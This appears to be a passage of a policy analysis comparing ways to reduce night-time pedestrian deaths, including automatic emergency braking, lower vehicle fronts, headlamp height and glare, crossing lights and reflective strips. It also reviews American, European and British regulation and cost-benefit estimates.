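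It is unknown whether reflective strips prevent deaths. In a 2006 Cochrane review of visibility aids for pedestrians and cyclists, Irene Kwan and James Mapstone found no trials that counted collisions or injuries. Crash records can't answer the question either. LTRC, Louisiana's transportation research centre, identified dark clothing as a key factor in pedestrian crashes at night, but many people who were not hit were probably wearing dark clothes too.

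About one American in 63,000 dies each year as a pedestrian in the dark. A trial would need to follow about three million people wearing reflective strips and three million without them for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that risk. Carmakers and insurers pay for large studies of braking systems, but no company earns enough from reflective ankle bands to fund a trial that size.

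Reflective strips cost only a few pounds, but they fail mainly because people don't wear them. Someone walking home from a bar has rarely thought to bring them, and many of the pedestrians killed at night have been drinking. A bag or coat can cover the strips, and a turning car's headlamps may not reach them until it is too late. They can also interfere with some cars' automatic braking. Strips are worth wearing on a dark road, but a policy that relies on them makes pedestrians responsible for preventing crashes in which they are the most likely to be killed.

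### Lower vehicle fronts

A low, sloping car usually hits an adult in the legs. The person tips onto the bonnet and may hit their head on it or on the windscreen. A tall, upright front hits an adult in the pelvis or chest, nearer the body's centre of mass, and tends to push the person forward and down onto the road, where the vehicle may run over them. The same front can hit a small child in the head.

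In *Vehicles with higher, more vertical front ends pose greater risk to pedestrians* (2023), IIHS described an analysis of 17,897 American crashes, each involving one vehicle and one pedestrian. Vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches (102 cm) high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than vehicles with sloping fronts and bonnets no higher than 30 inches (76 cm). Among vehicles with bonnets between those heights, those with blunt fronts were 26% more likely to kill than the low, sloping vehicles, while those with sloping fronts were about as safe as the low vehicles.

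In *The effect of front-end vehicle height on pedestrian death risk* (2024), the economist Justin Tyndall estimated that each extra 10 cm of front-end height raises the risk of death by 22%. Over the 25 cm between the two IIHS thresholds, that would compound to about 66%, somewhat more than IIHS found. Tyndall also estimated that limiting front-end height to 1.25 m would prevent 509 American pedestrian deaths a year, about 7% of the total.

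Neither analysis could measure impact speed well, because police seldom know it. If people drive pickups faster, or drive them more on fast roads, some of the apparent effect of height is due to speed. The physical explanation and the agreement between the studies make it likely that height matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The British government has acknowledged concern about taller SUV bonnets but has published no estimate of the harm. Cardiff has approved higher parking charges for large vehicles, including a surcharge on residents' permits for vehicles above 2.4 tonnes. Weight is a poor measure of bonnet height, since a low electric saloon can weigh more than a tall petrol SUV.

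The first pedestrian-protection criteria from NHTSA, the American regulator, cover the surface of the vehicle rather than its height. The 102 models that met them, announced in September 2026, came from only ten manufacturers. The tests fire dummy parts at a stationary vehicle: child and adult heads at the bonnet and windscreen area, an upper leg at the bonnet's front edge, and a complete lower limb at the bumper. Instruments estimate the risk of injury to the head, hips, knees and legs. A carmaker can pass by, for example, leaving space between the bonnet and the engine so that the metal can bend.

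These tests don't cover what happens when a pedestrian is thrown to the road or run over. They also set no maximum height, so a vehicle can pass without a lower front. NHTSA based them on European tests, which fire the head forms at 40 km/h (25 mph). Tefft estimates that only about one in ten pedestrians hit at that speed dies, so the tests leave out the faster crashes in which most victims die. The list also doesn't cover the whole market. Carmakers submit declarations that their models pass, and a model without a pass may have failed, be awaiting a result or never have been submitted.

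NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) describes the programme as consumer information rather than a compliance scheme, so carmakers don't have to pass its pedestrian tests. The agency delayed those tests by a year after the carmakers' trade body complained that it had not published the procedures. The trade body also objected that a pass-or-fail mark gives no credit for partial improvement, and NHTSA replied that simple marks had worked before. Fewer than 5% of vehicles had automatic braking that met NHTSA's criteria when it adopted them, compared with over 80% of 2023 models. But carmakers had also pledged to fit automatic braking during those years, so the marks can't explain the whole increase, and there is no similar pledge to lower bonnets.

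A lower front costs little if designers plan for it from the start, but buyers pay extra for vehicles that look tall and powerful, and the people who would benefit are not the customers. A lower front can't break down or be switched off, though an owner can undo the benefit by raising the suspension or fitting a rigid bar across the front.

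## How can automation and simple measures be compared on equal terms?

Researchers have measured braking systems, headlamps and street lights against different sets of crashes, so a 27% reduction for one and a 23% reduction for another don't show which would save more lives. Regulators use a short calculation to put measures on one scale:

annual benefit = N × E × S − H

N is the target population, the number of deaths a year that the measure could in principle prevent. E is its effectiveness, S is the share of vehicles or roads that have it, and H is the harm it causes, such as rear-end crashes after unnecessary braking. The regulator then converts the benefit to money and compares it with the cost.

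The calculation works only if every factor describes the same crashes. Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes with AEB, but this reduction may not apply equally to fatal crashes. Multiplying it by the 7,080 American pedestrian deaths of 2024 gives about 1,900 lives saved a year, whereas NHTSA estimated 238 for its braking rule, FMVSS 127.

Much of the gap comes from the target population. NHTSA left out pedestrians struck by heavy trucks, by turning cars or by the side of a vehicle. That left an average of 2,642 of about 6,200 deaths a year between 2016 and 2019, and 27% of 2,642 is about 710. Most of the rest comes from the baseline. Cicchino compared cars with and without AEB, but about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of it, so NHTSA counted only the gain from bringing existing systems up to the new standard.

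### The American braking rule

NHTSA made separate estimates for crashes into the vehicle ahead and crashes into pedestrians. The percentages here are its savings divided by its target populations:

| | Rear-end crashes | Pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes a year that AEB could address | 1.12 million | 23,000 |
| Deaths in those crashes | 394 | 2,642 |
| Deaths averted | 124 (31%) | 238 (9%) |
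| Injuries in those crashes | 142,611 | 17,689 |
| Injuries averted | 21,649 (15%) | 2,672 (15%) |

One of the rule's own tables puts the pedestrian target population at 2,508 deaths, which would make the 9% about 9.5%.

The rule's opening summary gives the total of 362 deaths averted as a yearly figure, while its detailed analysis gives it as the saving over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles. Both can be right only once every vehicle on the road complies. If sales are steady, each year's crashes will then involve compliant cars of every age, so the yearly saving will equal the lifetime saving of one model year. In the rule's first year, the saving would be a small fraction of 362.

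NHTSA's summary of benefits combines all light conditions, so the expected effectiveness at night has to be inferred. About 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. If that share also holds for the target population, about 2,030 of the 2,642 deaths happen at night. A rule that worked equally well by day and night would avert 9% of the night deaths. Even if all 238 averted deaths were at night, the share would be 12%. By NHTSA's estimate, better braking would therefore prevent only a modest share of night deaths.

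The estimated cost is also low. NHTSA expects most vehicles to need only new software, at $282 million a year, and 5% to need an added radar, at $72 million a year. If Americans buy about 15.5 million new light vehicles a year, the software costs about $18 per vehicle and the radar adds about $93 for each vehicle that needs it. Together, they average about $23 per new vehicle.

NHTSA values each death averted at $11.9 million and gives injuries smaller values according to severity. The total benefit is $9.2 billion, a little under half of it from deaths averted. Because the savings arrive over a vehicle's life, NHTSA discounts them, which reduces the total to $7.6 billion at 3% a year or $6.2 billion at 7%. Subtracting the $354 million cost leaves a net benefit of $7.3 billion or $5.8 billion.

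Carmakers objected that nobody could know whether software would be enough until they had fully reviewed their systems. Even if every new vehicle needed the extra radar, the cost would rise to about $1.7 billion a year, and the lower benefit figure would still be 3.6 times as large. NHTSA deducted nothing for crashes caused by unneeded braking, and in November 2026 it asked for data on that risk. Based on defect investigations, the deduction would probably be small.

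The rule would also pass a cost-benefit test if AEB did nothing for pedestrians in the dark. If the pedestrian savings fell in proportion to the share of pedestrian deaths (77%) and injuries (about half) that happen at night, the remaining benefits, mostly from rear-end crashes, would still be at least 12 times the cost. The analysis is therefore good evidence that the rule is worth having, but very weak evidence that it will help at night.

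The analysis also did not compare automatic emergency braking (AEB) with other measures. Congress had directed the agency to require AEB, so the agency did not have to decide whether the same money would save more lives if spent on better headlamps or crossing lights.

### The British package

The UK government's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) proposes to require 18 technologies on mass-produced vehicles. The EU has required them since 2022, and they are already mandatory in Northern Ireland. A study for the Department for Transport estimated that these 18, together with equipment that makes it easier to fit an alcohol interlock, could prevent more than 758,000 collisions and 65,000 casualties across the UK over 15 years.

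The package would prevent an average of about 50,000 collisions and 4,300 casualties a year. That is nearly 12 collisions for every casualty, so most of the prevented collisions must be ones that damage vehicles without hurting anybody. For comparison, more than 1,600 people were killed and 28,000 seriously injured in 2024. If all 4,300 casualties were deaths or serious injuries, the package would cut that toll by about 15%, but many of the casualties are presumably slight injuries.

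The consultation puts the cost of road deaths and injuries at over £40 billion a year, which allows a rough break-even test. Britain registers about 2 million new cars a year. If the package added £200 (an invented figure) to the price of each, it would cost £400 million a year and pay for itself if it eventually cut the £40 billion by 1%. A package that includes automatic braking, lane keeping and speed warnings should achieve that reduction.

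It is harder to tell how much of the saving the law itself would bring about. NHTSA counted only improvements on what carmakers already fit, whereas the British totals describe what the technologies could prevent, and they include Northern Ireland, where the law already requires them. The government says it is unclear how far manufacturers will sell different vehicles in Britain and the EU. If they sell the same cars in both, most of the benefit will arrive without a British rule.

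The package combines automation, such as emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, with simple design measures, such as a crash test for heads hitting the windscreen and a rule on how much of the road a lorry or bus driver must be able to see directly. A single total for 19 measures can't show which of them account for it. None of the 18 sets a limit on bonnet height or headlamp height.

### Three measures against the same deaths

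A fairer comparison measures each option against the same set of deaths. Of the 7,080 American pedestrian deaths in 2024, about 5,400 happened in the dark, roughly 2,500 on unlit roads and 2,900 on lit ones. NHTSA found that the front of a light vehicle struck 65% of the pedestrians who died in 2019. Applying that share to the 2024 night deaths leaves about 3,500 that AEB or better headlights could affect, 1,600 on unlit roads and 1,900 on lit ones.

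The AEB estimate applies Cicchino's 33% reduction in pedestrian crashes to lit roads, and either no reduction or the same 33% to unlit roads. The headlight estimate is for replacing every set that IIHS rates poor with one it rates good. Brumbelow found 23% fewer night pedestrian crashes with good headlights than with poor ones, and cars with poor headlights had 56% of the crashes in his study, so the overall reduction is about 13%.

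For crossing lights, suppose that a sixth of night deaths happen at junctions and crossings, roughly the national share for intersections. Suppose also that the lights help only where there are no lamps or where the lamps give under 5 lux, as they did at 64% of the "lit" sites measured in Michigan. That leaves about 730 deaths. The central effect is 20%, as Van Houten and colleagues assumed. The range runs from 2%, their pessimistic case, to 47%, which Beyer and Ker found for junctions and crossings.

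| Measure, fully deployed | Deaths averted a year, lit roads | Deaths averted a year, unlit roads | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian AEB, no effect on unlit roads | 630 | 0 | 630 | 20 more deaths to 1,060 fewer |
| Pedestrian AEB, one-third effect on unlit roads | 630 | 530 | 1,160 | 510 to 1,600 fewer |
| Good headlights in place of poor | 240 | 210 | 450 | 880 more deaths to 1,160 fewer |
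| Crossing lights | 60 | 85 | 145 | 15 to 340 fewer |

AEB comes first overall in both cases, but the order on unlit roads depends on how well AEB is assumed to work there. If it has no effect, it comes last, behind headlights and crossing lights. If it prevents a third of the deaths, it saves more lives than the other two combined. Cicchino's sample of crashes on unlit roads is too small to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

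The overall lead is also uncertain, because if AEB does nothing on unlit roads, its whole range lies within the range for headlights. One end of the headlight range is 880 extra deaths, but that figure reflects a small sample and is physically implausible.

The table assumes that deaths fall in proportion to crashes. This probably overstates how many deaths AEB prevents, because the systems seem to prevent slower crashes most often. According to IIHS (2022), a future system that worked well in the dark would instead reduce deaths proportionally more than injuries, because darkness accounts for a larger share of fatal crashes than of serious-injury crashes.

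Street lighting looks weak here mainly because crossings account for few of the deaths. Lighting whole stretches of road would cover about 4,400 deaths a year. At the 17% reduction in the Cochrane review, which was not statistically significant, that would avert about 740 of them, more than AEB would in the pessimistic case. It would also require lamps along an enormous length of rural highway.

If the whole $354 million cost of the American braking rule is divided among the 238 pedestrian deaths it averts, ignoring its benefits to people in cars, each death averted costs about $1.5 million. A set of crossing lights costs roughly $4,700 to $7,200 over ten years. If a city expects one pedestrian to die at night in the next decade across a group of 50 crossings, lighting them all costs $230,000 to $360,000 and averts a fifth of a death, which works out to $1.2 million to $1.8 million per death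 averted. Crossing lights at a city's worst sites therefore cost about as much per death averted as the braking rule, but they cost more at ordinary sites.

There is no comparable price for better headlamps. The carmaker FCA, now part of Stellantis, complained to NHTSA that modern lighting systems are expensive and that the economic analysis of the braking rule had left them out.

### Benefits overlap

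Adding up the rows of the table would count some people twice. Suppose good headlights prevent 23% of a set of crashes and AEB prevents 30%. Headlights leave 77 crashes out of every 100, and AEB then prevents 30% of those 77, which leaves 54. Together they prevent 46%, not 53%:

1 − (1 − 0.23) × (1 − 0.30) = 0.46

In the table, headlights and AEB at its more optimistic setting would together avert about 1,460 deaths, rather than the 1,610 that simple addition gives.

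This formula assumes that AEB works as well on the crashes that headlights don't prevent as it does on crashes overall. The combined reduction could be little more than 30% if both measures mostly prevent the same easy cases, such as a person in a pale coat on a slow street. It would be the full 53% if they prevent entirely different crashes.

Measures can also make each other more effective. The UK government expects lower speeds to improve automatic braking, and the stopping formula shows why. A car travelling at 45 mph whose system first detects a pedestrian at 28 m still hits them at about 28 mph. At 35 mph, the car can stop within 25 m, before reaching the pedestrian. Separate evaluations would not give either the lower limit or the braking system full credit for that outcome.

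### How slowly new-car rules take effect

The share S starts near zero for any rule that applies only to new cars. In Brumbelow's crash data, models from 2017 or later made up just over 40% of the vehicles in crashes by 2023, or about 6% for each model year. At that pace, a rule that took effect in September 2029 would cover about 40% of crashes by 2036, and the oldest cars would stay on the road for many years after that.

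If coverage grew by 6 percentage points a year, it would average about 30% over the first ten years. The American braking rule would prevent about 1,100 deaths in that decade, not 3,620. A road measure that prevented only 110 deaths a year from the start would match it over that period. A speed limit can work from the start because it applies to every car on the day the signs change. Crossing lights fall in between, because they help drivers of any car but a council has to install them one site at a time.

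The November 2026 proposal would move the American compliance date from 2029 to 2031. The delay would lead to at most about 720 additional deaths, the number that two model years of equipped cars would prevent over their lifetimes. The true figure would be lower because some carmakers would comply early anyway. Because of the slow start, many of these deaths would occur in the 2030s and 2040s, when few people would connect them with the decision.

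### What the formula leaves out

Some of what matters most doesn't appear in N, E, S or H.

Calculations of how safety measures overlap usually treat their failures as independent, but at night those failures often share a cause. As an invented example, suppose a driver fails to see one pedestrian in ten and AEB misses one in five. If the failures were independent, 2% of pedestrians would be missed by both. Now suppose that four encounters in five are easy ones, in which the driver fails 2% of the time and AEB 5%, and that the fifth involves a dark coat on an unlit road, where the driver fails 42% of the time and AEB 80%. The averages are still one in ten and one in five, but nearly 7% of pedestrians are now missed by both, more than three times as many. A badly aimed low beam would similarly make the same pedestrian harder to see for both the driver and a camera. Lower speeds and lower vehicle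 fronts don't depend on anyone seeing the pedestrian, so they are worth more as a backup than their individual percentages suggest.

Regulators can check some measures far more easily than others. They can check headlamp height on a truck of any age with a tape measure, but checking AEB takes a track, a dummy and a driving robot, and the result only shows how the system performs in a new car. The American rule relies on the car to warn its driver of a malfunction, and the 2026 proposal adds procedures to verify that it does. The British package includes event data recorders, which store what a car was doing just before a crash. The consultation says these would help measure the effect of most of the other systems. It also asks what rules might be needed to make sure owners keep the equipment working after registration. If nobody can check a measure on the road, its E may be lower than its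 trials suggest without anyone knowing.

The formula also counts a death the same way no matter who created the risk. A tall pickup's high headlamps let its driver see farther but shine into the mirrors of the driver ahead, and buyers have little reason to pay for protecting someone else. NHTSA used this argument for requiring pedestrian AEB instead of leaving it to ratings and consumer demand, because a system that protects people outside the car may spread more slowly than one that protects its occupants. The argument applies even more strongly to lower headlamps and bonnets.

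Some effects are real but hard to count. In its 2018 proposal on adaptive beams, NHTSA said the benefits of better visibility and the harm of glare "are difficult to quantify". A calculation that includes only the effects researchers have counted will tend to favour AEB, which prevents crashes that police record, and will undervalue a glare measure that lets a 75-year-old drive to see friends.

Updatable software is the one consideration that clearly favours automation. A carmaker can improve a braking system in cars it has already sold, while a lamp mounted at 1.07 m will stay at that height for the life of the truck. An estimate of AEB's effectiveness from 2017 models may therefore be too low for cars sold now. But an update can also make a system worse, or reduce one kind of error by increasing another, and the results of a certification test may no longer reflect how the car performs.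 It would be unwise to credit a system today with improvements that nobody has yet demonstrated in the dark.

### Removing the hazard first

People who favour simple measures often appeal to the hierarchy of controls, a workplace safety principle that ranks remedies by how little they depend on people or equipment working as intended. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, engineered safeguards, rules and training, and finally protective equipment. On night roads, this would put separating pedestrians from fast traffic at the top and reflective clothing at the bottom. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) would be in the middle, as an engineered safeguard that has to work when needed.

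The best argument for this ranking is that a device becomes less effective with each condition it depends on, while a lower bonnet doesn't have to detect pedestrians, brake in time or be switched on. Suppose a braking system detects 80% of pedestrians, brakes early enough for 90% of those, is switched on 95% of the time and is free of faults 95% of the time. It then protects only about 65% of pedestrians, although each of these figures is at least 80%.

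The hierarchy ranks remedies by reliability but ignores the size of the problem each one addresses. A remedy that always works on a small problem can save fewer people than one that works half the time on a large problem. Removing a hazard can also remove some protection. Headlight height, for example, involves what NHTSA describes as a traditional trade-off between seeing far ahead and preventing glare.

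A rough calculation suggests that a limit on headlamp height could cause about as many night crashes as it prevents. If glare contributes to 1% to 2.5% of single-vehicle night crashes, and the limit removed half of it, such crashes would fall by about 0.5% to 1.25%. But lowering a lamp from 1.07 m to 0.80 m at the same aim shortens its reach by 27 m. Brumbelow linked an extra 20 m of light along the road's edge with 5% fewer night crashes, so a tall vehicle that lost 27 m might have 6% or 7% more. If one vehicle in six were affected, crashes would rise by about 1% overall, which would cancel most or all of the gain. These figures come from different kinds of study, and a flatter aim could restore the reach, so the result is only a warning. Still, the hierarchy can't justify a strict height limit by itself, and its case is strongest for glare in mirrors.

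### Adding layers

The Safe System approach combines several measures instead of looking for a single best remedy. When NHTSA announced the braking rule, it presented the rule as one of several layers of protection, alongside safer roads, safer people, safer speeds and better care after a crash.

This is a reason to combine a moderate limit on headlight height with automatic levelling. Levelling corrects the tilt that a load causes, while the limit reduces glare in drivers' mirrors and lessens the glare if the levelling fails.

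Each safety layer costs money, and the Safe System gives no rule for when to stop adding them. Each new layer also has less harm left to prevent. If levelling works 95% of the time, a height limit helps with load-related oncoming glare only in the remaining 5%. Regulators would have to justify the limit mainly by the reduction in mirror glare and in glare that levelling can't correct, such as from a lamp that has worked loose. An official with a fixed budget still needs to apply the benefit formula to what each layer adds to the others.

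### Testing the result and ignoring the method

A third position is that regulators should set the result they want and let manufacturers choose how to reach it. NHTSA defended this approach when FCA complained that cars might need expensive headlamps to pass the dark tests of the braking rule. NHTSA replied that the rule did not require better lighting, and that manufacturers could pass by whatever means made most sense, such as better sensors, stronger brakes or better headlamps. FCA also suggested regulating the signal that the sensors send to the brakes, but NHTSA refused because what matters is whether the whole car avoids the crash.

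This argument is strong because the rule favors the cheapest method and does not need rewriting when engineers invent a better one. The rule also removes much of the disagreement over automation and simple design, since both face the same test.

But the details of a test can favor one technology over another. Makers of thermal cameras asked NHTSA for dummies that give off heat as people do, and AAA supported a thermal specification, but NHTSA said it did not yet have the research to write one. A car that relies on a thermal camera could therefore fail the test with a cold dummy, even if the camera would easily detect a warm person at night. NHTSA also lacked the evidence to specify clothes other than the standard black shirt and blue trousers, although clothing makes a large difference to some systems.

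Some rules deliberately favour one method over another. Under the British package's direct vision requirement, lorry and bus drivers must be able to see a minimum space around the vehicle without mirrors or cameras. A camera could show the same space, but the rule applies the hierarchy of controls by requiring a method with less to go wrong.

A performance rule for headlights would limit the light reaching another driver's eyes and mirrors, measured on the complete vehicle, without limiting lamp height. A carmaker could meet it with lower lamps, a beam angled further down, automatic levelling or an adaptive beam. NHTSA already tests adaptive beams this way. For a fair comparison with height limits, the test would have to include a loaded boot and a vehicle close ahead, and it would still reveal little about a ten-year-old truck with worn mountings. A performance rule would suit oncoming glare,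 which depends on aim, height and brightness together. For glare in mirrors, a maximum lamp height would achieve nearly the same result and be much easier to enforce.

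## What have regulators chosen, and on what grounds?

Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have all decided to require automatic braking on new cars. None of them limits bonnet height, and in Britain and the United States researchers and committees are still studying headlight glare. The strength of the evidence explains only part of this difference.

### From a pledge to an American braking rule

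The American requirement grew out of a voluntary promise. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market told NHTSA and IIHS that they would fit low-speed AEB to nearly all their new vehicles. They had until 2026 to include the heaviest pickups and vans, rated at 8,501 to 10,000 pounds. IIHS reports that Stellantis, the last company to finish, put AEB on every such vehicle it built in the year to August 2026.

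The pledge worked quickly, and about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had some form of AEB, seven years before any legal deadline. But it did not cover pedestrians or darkness, and its two tests go no faster than 25 mph, while most crashes of every severity happen above that speed, according to NHTSA. Manufacturers also vouch for their own warning systems. The 95% target covers a company's whole range up to 10,000 pounds, so a carmaker whose heavy pickups made up 5% of its sales could have left AEB off all of them.

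Congress acted before the pledge period ended. Bills in 2020 and 2021 had proposed requiring automatic emergency braking, and the infrastructure law of November 2021 directed the Department of Transportation to write such a requirement. NHTSA describes that mandate as covering collision warning and automatic braking, and gives separate reasons for including pedestrians.

When IIHS and its sister body HLDI petitioned NHTSA in March 2022, the agency already planned to start work by 2024 on a rule that included pedestrian AEB, according to IIHS. It had not said what the systems would have to do, so the main question was how strict the rule would be. The petitioners' crash data showed a need for better performance in the dark, because the systems had virtually no benefit on unlit roads. A track test in which a Toyota C-HR slowed substantially in the dark showed that engineers could meet that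 need.

American law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed an automatic emergency braking rule that included pedestrian tests in the dark in June 2023, received more than 1,000 comments and issued the final version in spring 2024. To show that the rule was practicable, it cited tests of model year 2019 and 2020 cars, many of which had repeatedly avoided hitting the test vehicle and the pedestrian dummy.

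The agency also had to explain why ratings would not be enough. About 65% of new vehicles met the vehicle-to-vehicle braking test in its New Car Assessment Program. Electronic stability control and rear-view cameras had each reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were part of that programme. NHTSA added that it was unclear whether pedestrian braking would spread as fast as vehicle-to-vehicle braking had, because pedestrian braking protects people outside the car.

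### The dispute over avoiding all contact

Carmakers accepted AEB but objected to a rule that a car fails a test if it makes any contact. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), petitioned NHTSA in June 2024, calling the rule impracticable and warning of unsafe side effects. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the rules on warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and rejected the other requests.

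The Alliance sued in January 2025. According to Noble in the Detroit News, it represents every major American carmaker except Tesla, and it denied opposing AEB or its widest possible use. The same month, the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, which delayed the November clarifications (NHTSA, 2025). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's overview, that carmakers did not know whether, when or in what form the rule would take effect.

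The worry about side effects has a basis in physics. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at a m/s² must start braking v/(2a) seconds before it would reach a stopped vehicle. At 7 m/s², that is 0.8 seconds at 25 mph, 1.6 seconds at 50 mph and 2.0 seconds at 62 mph. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, so at the two higher speeds a driver can still swerve after it is too late to stop.

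Below about 28 mph, the system can wait to brake until it is too late for the driver to steer clear. Above that speed, it has to brake while an attentive driver may still be about to change lanes. At 50 mph, it has to brake about 0.7 seconds, or 16 m, before the driver's last chance to steer clear. That may be one reason why carmakers readily accepted tests at 12 and 25 mph but took the government to court over tests at higher speeds.

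The argument is a good one for the vehicle tests, where allowing the car to touch the target at 5 mph would reduce safety very little. It is weaker for pedestrians, who can fall and be badly hurt in an impact that the car's occupants would hardly feel.

### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of 2030. The document is a notice of proposed rulemaking, although the agency wrote in the headline of its press release that it "extends" the mandate. The public has 60 days from the notice's publication to comment, and the 2029 date remains the law unless NHTSA issues a final rule changing it.

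NHTSA's reason is that the technology has progressed less than it expected, and it cites the trouble 2025 models had at high speed and in low light. It also wants comments on whether the rule is practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking. Carmakers raised both points in 2024, so NHTSA could change other parts of the rule as well as the date.

The sharpest criticism came from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of consumer, medical and police groups and insurers. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group's president, Cathy Chase, calls the delay unnecessary, arguing that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry was given more than five years to comply. She adds that the same department is hurrying to put automated vehicles on the road even though they rely on automatic braking, and asks NHTSA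 not to weaken the rule's requirements.

The 90% figure does not help her case much, because those cars only have to have met the pledge's tests. Automated vehicles aren't a close comparison either, since many of them carry lidar and other sensors that would add a lot to the price of a family car. The time remaining is a better argument. Carmakers built the 2025 models four years or more before the deadline, so their results show what companies do before they have to comply. Far more 2024 models than 2023 models passed every run of IIHS's stationary-car tests, which suggests how quickly carmakers can improve.

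How much extra time carmakers need depends on whether they must change software or hardware. In 2024 NHTSA expected most of them to comply by updating software, and if that is still true, nearly three years should be enough. If cars need new radars, cameras or headlamps to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at 45 mph, the delay is easier to defend, because engineers settle a model's hardware years before it goes on sale. NHTSA does not address this in its press release.

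The agency also doesn't have to delay every requirement. Its 2023 proposal staggered the deadlines, with most of the rule taking effect after three years and some of the pedestrian tests a year later. The agency could keep the 2029 deadline for the daytime tests and the lower-speed vehicle tests, and give carmakers until 2031 to pass the tests they now fail. This would still delay protection for pedestrians in the dark, but not for drivers and passengers in rear-end crashes.

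### Rewriting the lighting standard by negotiation

The American lighting standard, FMVSS 108, has changed slowly. Until 1983 it allowed only sealed headlamps of set shapes and sizes, and carmakers could not fit adaptive beams until 2022, nine years after Toyota petitioned for permission. NHTSA announced a wider rewrite on 6 October 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards*. It covers glare, LEDs, automatic high beams, replaceable light sources, test procedures for plastic lenses, and closer alignment with international rules.

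Headlamp height and aim are also on the list. The press release mentions only their effect on what the driver can see, but Reuters reports that NHTSA will also look at their effect on glare. Including glare matters because a review of the driver's view alone would favour tall lamps. Some members of Congress want a maximum brightness instead. FMVSS 108 already limits the light a lamp may send at certain angles, so a new cap would help only if it accounted for the lamp's height and aim.

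NHTSA will use negotiated rulemaking, a procedure governed by the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Normally an agency drafts and publishes a rule and then hears objections, often through petitions and lawsuits, as happened with the braking rule. Under this procedure, representatives of the affected groups first try to agree on a text with the help of a neutral facilitator. The agency then publishes a proposal and takes public comments as usual. The negotiation adds a stage but is supposed to save time later.

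Transportation secretary Sean Duffy will appoint up to 18 members from lighting manufacturers, equipment associations, safety organisations, research institutions and engineering associations. The public had until 9 November to nominate members and comment on the committee's scope. Mobility Engineering Tech's *WCX* (2026) reports that NHTSA chief counsel Peter Simshauser had told engineers earlier in the year that the lighting and tyre standards were "long overdue for pretty deep overhauls". He presented the wider reforms as a way to cut the cost of cars.

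In 1995, NHTSA proposed a committee to negotiate the shape of the low beam, which would have been the agency's first formal negotiation over a safety standard (Federal Register, 1995). General Motors had asked to sell headlamps that garages could aim only with a new optical device costing about $3,000, compared with about $250 for the existing mechanical kind. Data that the company sent with its request indicated that most inspectors didn't use mechanical aimers. They shone the lamps at a wall and judged the aim by eye, although American beams of the time, unlike European and Japanese ones, had no clear edge to judge by.

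The proposed committee would have up to 25 members and about ten months to recommend a beam with a sharper edge, which might also serve as a worldwide model. The 2026 announcement calls the new effort the first negotiated rulemaking on lighting in more than 25 years, so the earlier one evidently went ahead. American low beams now commonly have a visible cut-off, and Bullough's measurements show that headlamp aim became more consistent between 2016 and 2022.

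The 1995 problem suited negotiation because almost everyone stood to gain. Inspectors would get a beam they could check by eye, and manufacturers would get a lamp they might sell everywhere. Much of the 2026 list is similar. In *U.S. moves to modernize headlight standards*, Bomey (2026) reports Brumbelow's complaint that American rules still keep out most existing adaptive beams, and lamp makers would welcome a change to those rules.

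A limit on headlamp height is different, because it would help drivers of low cars but burden companies that sell tall trucks. The 1990 law requires agencies to consider whether a committee is reasonably likely to reach consensus in a fixed time. If the committee needs consensus, a few members can block a limit, so it is more likely to agree to allow something than to forbid it. A rule like the UN's, which makes higher lamps point further down, has a better chance than a height limit because nobody would have to redesign a truck.

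The membership may matter as much as the procedure. In 1995 NHTSA planned to include state vehicle officials, dealers and repair shops. The 2026 announcement names none of these groups, though they deal with headlamps that have slipped out of aim. Safety organisations will have seats, but IIHS, the best known of them for its headlight research, argues that too little light causes far more crashes than glare. There may be no member who treats the problem of drivers with cataracts as a priority.

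Alignment with international rules could increase glare or reduce it, because those rules tie aim to height but also allow much brighter high beams.

### European and UN rules

The EU has required a package of safety technologies, including automatic braking, on new types of car since July 2022. Its rules for detecting pedestrians and cyclists apply from July 2024 to new types and from July 2026 to all new cars. "New types" are models first approved after the relevant date, so older designs can stay on sale for a while.

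The technical requirements come from UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic braking in cars. As first adopted, it requires at least 2,000 lux of natural light for the pedestrian test, which is daylight on a dull day. It allows systems to perform less well in other conditions. A European car can therefore meet the legal requirement for pedestrian braking without having its braking tested at night. The American rule is much stricter on this point, but no carmaker has to comply with it yet.

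Europe is ahead on headlamps. The UN requirement for automatic levelling now covers only light sources above 2,000 lumens, but it will extend to all new types of car in September 2027, according to Driving Vision News. That threshold makes little sense as protection against glare, because a heavy boot tilts a 1,900-lumen LED as far as a 3,000-lumen xenon lamp. It also lets designers avoid the cost of levelling by choosing a slightly weaker light source. Because the change applies only to new types, cars without automatic levelling will still be common on European roads in the late 2030s.

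### Britain: 18 technologies and more research

Britain left the EU before the 2022 package took effect and did not adopt it at the time. Northern Ireland did, in 2024, because EU vehicle standards still apply there. The Road Safety Strategy of January 2026 set a target to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. The government's press release, *Thousands of lives to be saved under bold new Road Safety Strategy* (2026), referred to mandating 18 technologies, though ministers had only just opened a consultation on them.

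The decision came on 16 July. *All new vehicles in Britain to be fitted with life-saving technology*, by Brake, a road safety charity that had campaigned for the change, reports that the Department for Transport cited broad support and that the requirement will start next year. The law will be called Dev's Law, after Dev Naran, an eight-year-old who died in 2018 when a lorry hit the stationary car he was in on a motorway. His mother, Meera Naran, had campaigned for automatic braking since then.

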